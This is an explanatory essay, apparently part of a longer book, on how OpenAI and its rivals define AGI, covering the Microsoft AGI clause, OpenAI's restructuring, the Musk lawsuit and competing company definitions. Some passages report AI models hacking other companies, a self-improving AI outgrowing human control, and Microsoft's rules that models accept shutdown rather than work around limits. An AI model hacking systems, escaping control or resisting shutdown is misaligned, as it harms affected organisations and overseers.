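Altman's main argument is that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. He uses this to explain why OpenAI does things that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. For ordinary people to have powerful AI, he argues, somebody has to build enough data centres to make it cheap. *OpenAI public policy agenda* (OpenAI, 2026), published that June, presents the five principles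 as the guide to the company's work.

Five days after the policy agenda, OpenAI published a more specific plan by Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They say OpenAI began as a research laboratory, became a product company when its research turned out to be useful, and is now entering a third phase, in which its task is to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. They list three main goals.

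The first goal is an automated AI researcher. OpenAI believes that by March 2028 AI systems working with its staff may do a significant fraction of its research. Altman and Pachocki say they need this for safety as well as speed, because alignment is a hard research problem and people will need AI's help to solve it. But the same researcher can also make models more capable. If it made both kinds of research ten times as fast, the ratio of safety progress to capability progress would stay the same, although OpenAI said in 2023 that this ratio had to improve. Everyone outside OpenAI would also have a tenth of the time to adapt. The plan partly addresses this by calling for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary.

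OpenAI's second goal is to accelerate the economy, through faster scientific progress and higher productivity, while making sure that people share the gains widely.

The third is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki don't define "personal AGI". Under the Charter's definition, it would mean giving every person something better than a staff of professionals, but under the definition in *Three Observations* it might mean a very good assistant. Testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a freelance project, and at that price one project for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people would cost $1.2 trillion. If prices fell tenfold a year, as Altman claims in his second observation, the same work would cost $12 billion two years later. The goal therefore depends on that observation being right.

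### Safety and business, or learning and access

*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* presents the critics' case. Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that the 2024 filing omits "safely" and that the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is also gone. He thinks these changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI puts profits ahead of the safety of its products. He adds that it will be hard to hold the boards of the company and its nonprofit parent accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

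The missing word "safely" is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI took the 2024 sentence from a Charter that it wrote before it had a for-profit arm, and that Charter has a whole section on safety. The lost phrase about financial return is better evidence, since Altman himself says that the need for capital changed the company. The specific commitments that OpenAI has stopped repeating are even better evidence. To keep a promise to publish research or help a rival, the company would have to give something up. Outsiders could also tell whether it had kept such a promise, while hardly anyone could check whether it had "safely" benefited humanity.

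OpenAI sees the same history as a process of learning. In *Our principles*, Altman recalls that the company was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He now calls that "a misplaced worry", but says it led OpenAI to discover gradual release, which he counts among the most important things it has figured out. The episode shows that developers can overestimate a danger, but it doesn't show much about stronger models. Altman warns in the same text that extremely capable ones may make it easier to create a new pathogen. Gradual release also suits online services better than published weights, because a company can shut down a service but can't take back a file that thousands of people have copied.

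The claim that access spreads power is partly right. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is less at the mercy of a landlord if an AI can explain the lease. But access to a system doesn't bring control over it. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America. A household with electricity can run whatever appliances it likes, but it doesn't set the price or decide whom to disconnect. Competition, open weights and regulation can limit the supplier's power, and OpenAI supports some of each in its 2026 texts, including public oversight and democratic decisions that aren't "just made by AI labs". Without such limits, a company could give everybody access and still have more power than any of its customers.

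One of the five principles commits OpenAI to being transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. But Altman left out the pledge to stop and assist without explaining why, and didn't mention the Charter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the pledge still stands, and to describe what it has done to prepare to keep it.

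## What has depended on the word AGI at OpenAI

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft were easier to enforce in court than its mission to benefit humanity. For nearly seven years, those contracts contained the AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights once OpenAI reached AGI. Billions of dollars for the two companies therefore depended on the meaning of AGI, which researchers couldn't agree on.

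### Capped profits and a licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because donations wouldn't cover the cost of computing power. It capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. OpenAI reasoned that AGI might earn far more than any ordinary business, and that the public should get the excess.

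Microsoft's licence, announced that July, applied the same idea to technology. OpenAI explained that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for computers but would change its focus, so it chose to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft could sell what OpenAI made before AGI but would have no claim on AGI itself.

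OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) says that declaring AGI would restrict Microsoft's access to future technology, while Willison says it would cancel Microsoft's commercial rights altogether. Fortune's version fits the phrase "pre-AGI" better, since a model built before AGI would still be pre-AGI afterwards.

An early declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable systems to itself, while each year of delay gave Microsoft another year of new models to sell. The Charter's definition also gave OpenAI a lot of freedom over when to declare AGI. In the invented town with five occupations, the board could have counted tasks and declared AGI, and Microsoft would have had to argue that wages were the right measure.

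OpenAI had good reasons not to declare AGI. It ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and other investors would have noticed how it treated a partner that had invested more than $13 billion. The power to declare AGI was probably worth more to OpenAI as a bargaining chip than if it had been used. Microsoft still reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too soon (Fortune, 2025).

The clause may also have affected OpenAI's research. According to Fortune, Wired reported that people at OpenAI disagreed over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later. Microsoft could have held OpenAI to a published scale. The same concern probably explains why Altman added the footnote about Microsoft to *Three Observations*.

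### A hundred billion dollars

The companies reportedly agreed on a financial threshold for AGI in 2023. They didn't disclose it, but The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms in December 2024. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the most they could ever receive. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Decoder describes the figure as an addition to the Charter's standard, so the systems would also have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

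The threshold was a reasonable commercial term, though it makes no sense as an account of intelligence. The number came from the profit caps. Once OpenAI's systems could earn that much, its earliest investors could expect their full return, and Microsoft would have less to lose when its licence ended.

It also made an early declaration almost impossible, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI early, but excellent technology alone would no longer have been enough to do so. Microsoft would have kept its rights for longer if OpenAI's business did badly.

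Even the $100 billion figure left room for argument. The reported wording doesn't include a period, so a system could reach the total by making $20 billion a year for five years or $2 billion a year for fifty. The wording also concerns the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a system was able to earn the money even though the company chose to charge less. These questions would have been more familiar to a court than the nature of intelligence, but not necessarily easier to decide.

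A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that's right, the clause was a weaker threat by then than it had been in 2019. Fortune reported in August 2025 that Microsoft was still pressing OpenAI to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal.

### The expert panel

Under a new agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) doesn't name the experts, explain who would choose them or define AGI. OpenAI could no longer decide alone that AGI had been reached, but it could still delay that decision, since the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration.

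The agreement also reduced what a declaration would change. The table compares it with the terms that replaced it six months later.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032; no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
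| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Where customers can use OpenAI's models in their own software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud |

In October 2025, OpenAI still had much to gain from an early declaration of AGI, because it could then stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft and sell its models through Microsoft's competitors. A late declaration would benefit Microsoft, but Microsoft had protected its most important right, which was to sell OpenAI's models after AGI.

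The new agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. So even Microsoft had one reason to welcome an early declaration, though OpenAI described the limits as far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The Decoder pointed out that the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had belittled the term while their lawyers wrote it into contracts. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. In a podcast that February, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed the idea of a company declaring that it had reached an AGI milestone. Nadella may well have believed this, but it was also in Microsoft's interest, since at the time OpenAI could have used such a milestone to take away some of Microsoft's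 rights.

### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement the same day to reassure people that their own deal still stood. In the version published by OpenAI (2026), they said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same. Each company's interest in an early or late declaration was therefore unchanged. The statement doesn't give the definition.

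Two months later they removed the clause. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took those words to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion for each year from the start of 2026. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have received $20 billion if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, and $100 billion if it had done so at the end of 2035. Under the April terms, it would get $50 billion in both cases, or less if the payments reached the cap. Neither company now gains under the contract from the timing of a declaration, so Microsoft no longer has to worry that AGI will come early, or OpenAI that it will come late or that experts will refuse to recognise it.

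The companies chose dates and amounts of money, which are much easier to check, instead of writing a better definition of AGI.

### The foundation and the attorneys general

The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft was part of a larger reorganisation. In 2024 OpenAI announced plans to raise billions of dollars by ending the limits on investors' profits (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Its original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), but by then it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

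The attorneys general of California and Delaware both had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

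The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. The restructuring removed the profit caps and gave Microsoft about 27 per cent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and the foundation about 26 per cent.

Ending the caps on investors' returns changed who would benefit from AGI. If the caps had totalled $100 billion, with investors paid first, the foundation would have received nothing from a payout of $100 billion and $900 billion from a payout of $1 trillion. With a 26 per cent stake, it would receive $26 billion and $260 billion.

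| Total paid out | Foundation's share with caps | Foundation's share with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The foundation does better under the new structure if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and much worse if AGI earns the enormous sums that the caps were meant for. (It also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap.) Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, argued for the change in a statement quoted in Macau Daily Times' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. He said the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", which is a fair description of the exchange. OpenAI could add that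 investors might not have funded the work if it had kept the caps. In that case the company would never have reached them, and the foundation's right to everything above them would have been worth less than its 26 per cent stake.

The attorneys general agreed not to object, on several conditions. The new company must have the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

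These powers are real but have weak points. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the nonprofit's control depend on a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board is free to give up. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or a change of control. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but the agreement contains no veto. Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the people who supervise the company could also sit on its board. Directors must ignore the shareholders only on safety issues, and somebody has to decide what counts as one. Launching a more persuasive chatbot, for example, could be a safety decision or a commercial one.

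The California agreement mentions AGI several times but doesn't define it, and doesn't need to, because none of its duties begin or end when AGI arrives. The safety committee can stop the release of any model, whether or not it is called AGI. Under the old Microsoft contract, however, important rights depended on that label.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated $38 million, went to court to enforce its original purpose. He first sued in early 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). His original complaint asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. To decide that, a judge would have had to choose a definition of AGI and apply it to GPT-4, which had just been the subject of the "sparks" dispute.

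By the time the trial began in Oakland in late April 2026, the case was about charity law. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the mission to benefit humanity and turning the organisation into a profit-making company. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, he said he had given the money to support a research laboratory working for everyone's benefit, and that they had misused it. His legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he also accused Microsoft of helping them.

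On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and he had filed four years after his last contribution. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, which the judge suggested would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Fortune, 2026).

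The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, because the jurors never reached that question or the one about Microsoft's role. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also didn't consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival AI business. The main practical result was to remove an obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. Unless Musk wins an appeal, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission.

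### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's leaders talked about AGI more freely after the clause ended. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. In August he told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI (Heath, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, 26 August 2026). People outside the company can't easily test that prediction, because they can't use the system and because it depends on what Altman would be willing to call AGI.

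Six days later, Altman attached much less importance to the word in the first episode of the Sources podcast, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, released on 1 September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* quotes him as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". When the interviewer asked how significant declaring AGI would be, he replied, "I don't think it matters". He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

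Brockman went further on 3 September, at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. "I think we're there," he said, though he left others to decide for themselves, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He expected people to look back in a couple of years and say that AGI was created around that time, and added that "it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes the claim that AGI had arrived as Brockman's personal belief. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that AGI was now a "mission concept", according to Siegler.

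Within nine days, OpenAI's two most prominent leaders had described AGI as due by the end of the year, as "sort of" here, and as here. These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because Altman and Brockman may have had different thresholds in mind. But Brockman could hardly have spoken so casually a year earlier. Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI would have gone to an expert panel, and reporters and Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether his remark was one. If the panel had agreed that AGI had been reached, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would have ended.

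The end of the clause removed only one of the reasons to doubt what OpenAI says about AGI. Information Age reports that OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, is preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the publication that he agreed with Altman about the marketing term, but that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Microsoft no longer loses anything if OpenAI says that AGI has arrived, and saying so may attract investors and customers. Brockman's statement is therefore weak evidence about the model, and its test results are better evidence.

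Calling AGI a "mission concept" should have consequences of its own, since the mission is about who benefits from AGI. If AGI is still to come, the company can answer criticism by pointing to what it will do then, but if Brockman is right, people can already ask who benefits from GPT-6 Astra and who doesn't. OpenAI will have to address its progress in the report on the mission that California requires it to publish at least once a year.

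OpenAI has adopted a different target, an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki said they would "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This goal is more specific than AGI, and outsiders could check parts of it, such as whether the system can plan an experiment and run it without help. But if OpenAI writes the definition after seeing what its systems can do, outsiders will again have trouble telling whether it has succeeded.

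A narrower label, "critical" for cybersecurity, affected GPT-6 Astra's release much more than the word AGI did. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI gave that rating under its own safety rules. Fried explains that such a model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Once OpenAI realised that Astra might reach that level, it slowed the release to do more safety testing, and it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The possibility that the model was AGI led to no comparable restrictions.

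## How other developers describe the goal

Most of OpenAI's competitors are also trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at mental work, but only some call it AGI. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), David Krueger, who heads the AI-risk group Evitable, says Meta and Anthropic have been as clear as OpenAI about working on AGI. Yet Meta writes about "personal superintelligence" and Anthropic about "powerful AI".

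### Three thresholds at Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He sets this standard because the human mind is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. The range includes what the most gifted people have done. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that he has proposed testing for this by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

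The examiners would know the answer, but the model couldn't have memorised it. Some clues were already available. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. The model would have to see that these belonged to one problem, whereas an open problem in mathematics has already been stated.

The result could be hard to interpret, though. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model is trained on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data. It might also succeed because a modern footnote in a scanned book or the examiners' question hinted at the answer. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed, so a model that failed could still be well above the human average.

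Shane Legg sets a much lower threshold, which he calls "minimal AGI": an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He chose this level because a higher standard would exclude many people, while a lower one would admit systems that fail at things we expect anyone to be able to do. He reserves "full AGI" for systems that can also match exceptional people, so Hassabis's test is a test of full AGI.

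On Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg suggested a test for minimal AGI in which the system would first attempt a wide range of ordinary cognitive tasks. If it passed, a team would spend a month or more looking for something that people can typically do and it can't. Morris and colleagues proposed a similar rule. Here too, the result might depend on whether rare mistakes count.

The company's 2025 safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, uses a third threshold, the "Exceptional" level of Morris and colleagues. A system at that level matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A high threshold makes sense for a safety plan, since precautions that would stop a typical office worker might not stop an expert hacker. But someone at Google DeepMind who mentions AGI could mean a system comparable to an ordinary adult, a top specialist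 or Einstein.

### Anthropic's "country of geniuses"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), rejected the term AGI as imprecise and full of "sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
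- It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

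Amodei summarizes the goal as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is more ambitious than most versions of AGI. It combines what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence, and comes close to quality superintelligence. The second property is harder to achieve than the first. A system could be a better biologist than any Nobel laureate and still edit video worse than a good professional.

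He compares AI with great scientists because he is interested in how much it could speed up science. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. He therefore thinks many more researchers of that quality could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doesn't expect instant cures, because cells still grow at their own speed and clinical trials take time.

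In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but used it to discuss danger. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and able to take ten mental actions in the time everyone else takes one. In thinking time alone, that is equivalent to 500 million people. He answered the objection that they would have no bodies by saying that they could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design new robots, and that people already do a lot of work for others they have never met.

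He had also become more concerned about AI that builds better AI. In 2024 he discussed this in a footnote and expected the effect to be smaller than readers might imagine. By 2026, AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought one generation of models might soon build the next without human help.

### Meta's billions of superintelligences

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the goal of "personal superintelligence for everyone" in July 2025, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. He explained his reasons in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). He wants everyone to have an agent that understands their goals and works on them around the clock, helping with health, money, hobbies and work. He describes superintelligence only as "beyond human capacity", without giving a threshold, but is much more specific about who should have it.

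He argues that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence", because people's values conflict and a single system would have to favour some over others. He would rather have billions of agents, each aligned with one person's goals, that keep one another in check. He suggests that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

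Meta's pricing plan weakens this example. Meta would offer a free version but auction extra computing power, so a landlord might bring a much stronger AI lawyer to court than a tenant could afford. The argument also works less well for weapons than for lawsuits, because a defender against engineered diseases may have to stop every attack. Zuckerberg says this risk calls for "additional humility" and proposes tighter control of dangerous materials.

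Zuckerberg's hardest problem is AI that improves itself. He thinks any laboratory that doesn't give such a system a lot of computing power will fall behind, but fears it could become more powerful than everyone else combined. His solution is for people to direct the great majority of computing power. But if a self-improving system had 10 per cent of the world's computing power and became 100 times as efficient while everyone else's AI stayed the same, it would have about 92 per cent of the effective total. His plan therefore works only if other people's agents get the same improvements quickly.

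Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that anyone could control such systems. He pointed to at least three recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies (Fortune, 2026). Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that "access is not power", because when one of the world's largest platforms supplies a personal agent, the platform remains in control.

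### Microsoft's limits on autonomy

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, now runs Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". He said Microsoft would instead build "humanist superintelligence", which he described as very advanced AI that stays under human control, mostly works in particular domains and has "real restrictions on autonomy".

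His reason is that nobody knows how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter than people. Developers would have to make it safe again after each improvement, and every other laboratory and government would have to do the same with theirs. He expects specialised systems to be easier to control. His main example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnosed 85 per cent of a set of very difficult medical cases, while doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, managed about 20 per cent at most.

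Under Bostrom's definition, a medical system like this isn't a superintelligence because, like Deep Blue, it greatly exceeds people in only one domain. But Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported, which would require a very general system. So the limit on autonomy sets his plan apart more than the limit on breadth does.

This is also a change from Suleyman's earlier thinking. In 2023, before he joined Microsoft, he proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million online. Melanie Mitchell told Scienceline that making a million dollars was a "misguided" test of human-level intelligence. It would be a reasonable test of autonomy, though, which Suleyman now wants to restrict.

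Microsoft has since made its limits more specific. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that will guide the company's models from 2027. Suleyman regards the draft as a kind of constitution for them, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Outsiders could test both requirements much more easily than a promise to serve humanity.

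Microsoft could lose customers because of these limits. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and says companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this.

### Goals without a definition

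Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in 2024. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that this focus protects its work from short-term commercial pressure. Its short public statement doesn't define superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described a mind that could learn to do any job, rather than one that already knew how, and compared it to a very able and eager 15-year-old. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence. While the company has no product, outsiders can't test its progress or its promise to keep safety ahead of capability.

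Elon Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, to "understand the true nature of the universe". He argues that an AI with this goal would want to preserve people because they are an interesting part of the universe. That isn't very reassuring, since a biologist can find mice interesting and still dissect them. Musk has separately defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, which resembles Good's ultraintelligent machine.

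The Chinese company DeepSeek says it is dedicated to making AGI a reality, but it doesn't set a threshold for it either. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the news outlet 36Kr that human thought might essentially be a process of language, so he expects language models to lead to AGI. He also called mathematics and code natural testing grounds because, like Go, they are closed systems with checkable results.

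Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more specific. In September 2025 he described AGI as a system with general human cognitive abilities that would free people from 80 per cent of their daily work. He sees it as a step towards superintelligence that improves itself. But he didn't specify whether the 80 per cent refers to tasks, hours or wages, and in the invented town with five occupations, whether AGI had arrived depended on which of these was measured.

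### The wordings compared

| Developer and term | Breadth | Level compared with people | Autonomy | Physical work | One system or many | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: AGI (Hassabis) | All human cognitive abilities | Includes the greatest scientists | Not specified | Not required | Not specified | Partly, with the 1911 test |
| Google DeepMind: minimal AGI (Legg) | Ordinary cognitive tasks | Typical person | An agent, degree not specified | Not required | Not specified | Yes, with access to the system |
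| Anthropic: powerful AI | Most fields and all computer work | Above the best experts | Works alone for weeks | Only through machines it controls | Millions of copies | Mostly, one field at a time |
| Meta: personal superintelligence | Every part of a person's life | "Beyond human capacity" | Works all day on its user's goals | Not specified | Billions of agents | No, there is no threshold |
| Microsoft: humanist superintelligence | Mostly one domain per system | Far above people in that domain | Restricted | Not specified | Several specialised systems | Yes, for each domain and some limits |
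| Safe Superintelligence: superintelligence | Can learn any job (Sutskever) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | One product | No, there is no product |
| xAI: AGI (Musk) | Not specified | Above the smartest person | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No, there is no list of tasks |
| DeepSeek: AGI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No, though anyone can test its open models |
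| Alibaba: AGI | General cognitive abilities | Human level | Takes over 80 per cent of daily work | Not specified | Not specified | Only if it states a unit |

Developers that avoid the word AGI can have equally ambitious goals. Anthropic's powerful AI would far exceed Legg's minimal AGI, and Meta also wants to go beyond human ability. Microsoft is the only developer in the table that makes limited autonomy part of its goal. Meta wants people to choose their agents' goals, but Zuckerberg would also let some self-improving AI direct its own.

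Critics suspect that each company chooses the description that suits its business. In *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts Meta's interest in home life with the office agents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell, and notes that Meta wants people to use its assistant through its own smart glasses. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treats Microsoft's announcement as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI, although Suleyman rejects talk of such a race. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) note that the company's deal with OpenAI had limited what Suleyman could do. A different name also helped to distinguish his project from OpenAI's. Quartz was equally sceptical of Amodei's 2026 warning, which it said came from "a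 podium built out of venture capital".

The descriptions fit the products, but that doesn't show which came first. Somebody who wants AI to do expert work may well start a company that sells it to experts. A better test of sincerity is how much a company stands to lose from its description. Microsoft could lose sales if its models stop at a rule that a rival's would work around. Amodei's warnings make regulation of his own products more likely, though they also make those products sound impressive. Meta would lose little from most of Zuckerberg's recommendations, such as wide distribution and no delays to releases. The main exception is his promise of a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see what people tell their agents, which would be a real sacrifice for an advertising company if most people used it.

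## How the question moved from whether to when

The companies building AI disagree about what they are aiming for, but they all assume it is achievable. For most of the field's history, that assumption needed defending. Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have argued that no machine could have general intelligence, or that nobody could build one that did, and some still do.

### Skills that nobody can write down

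The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case against human-level AI in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI programs then mostly followed rules that people had written for them, and Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work that way. An experienced driver slows down before a sharp bend without consulting a rule about speed and curvature, and probably couldn't state one. People also rely on a lot of common sense, such as knowing that a tray tips if all the glasses are at one end. Writing this knowledge down as rules requires further rules about when each one applies, with no obvious end. Dreyfus thought people acquire it by having bodies and growing up among other people.

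He was largely right about programs built from written rules. Researchers spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand and never got close to general intelligence. But a modern language model learns from examples, so nobody had to give it a rule for recognising sarcasm.

Dreyfus's point about bodies has held up better, since models that can write a sonnet still can't reliably load a dishwasher. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, devoted a chapter of its report on the future of the field to AI with a body. In it, researchers agree with Dreyfus that intelligence depends on interacting with a real environment, but they see "no intrinsic obstacles" to building machines that do this as well as people.

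### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true formulas unproved. He constructed a formula that in effect means "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove it, so the formula is true.

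The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his key claim, that there are formulas the system can't prove "but which we can see to be true". His argument runs as follows:

1. A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system.
2. That system has a Gödel formula, which the computer can't prove.
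3. A human mathematician can see that the formula is true.
4. The mathematician is therefore not equivalent to that computer, or to any other, because the same argument works for each.

The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version that covers every method of proof available to people.

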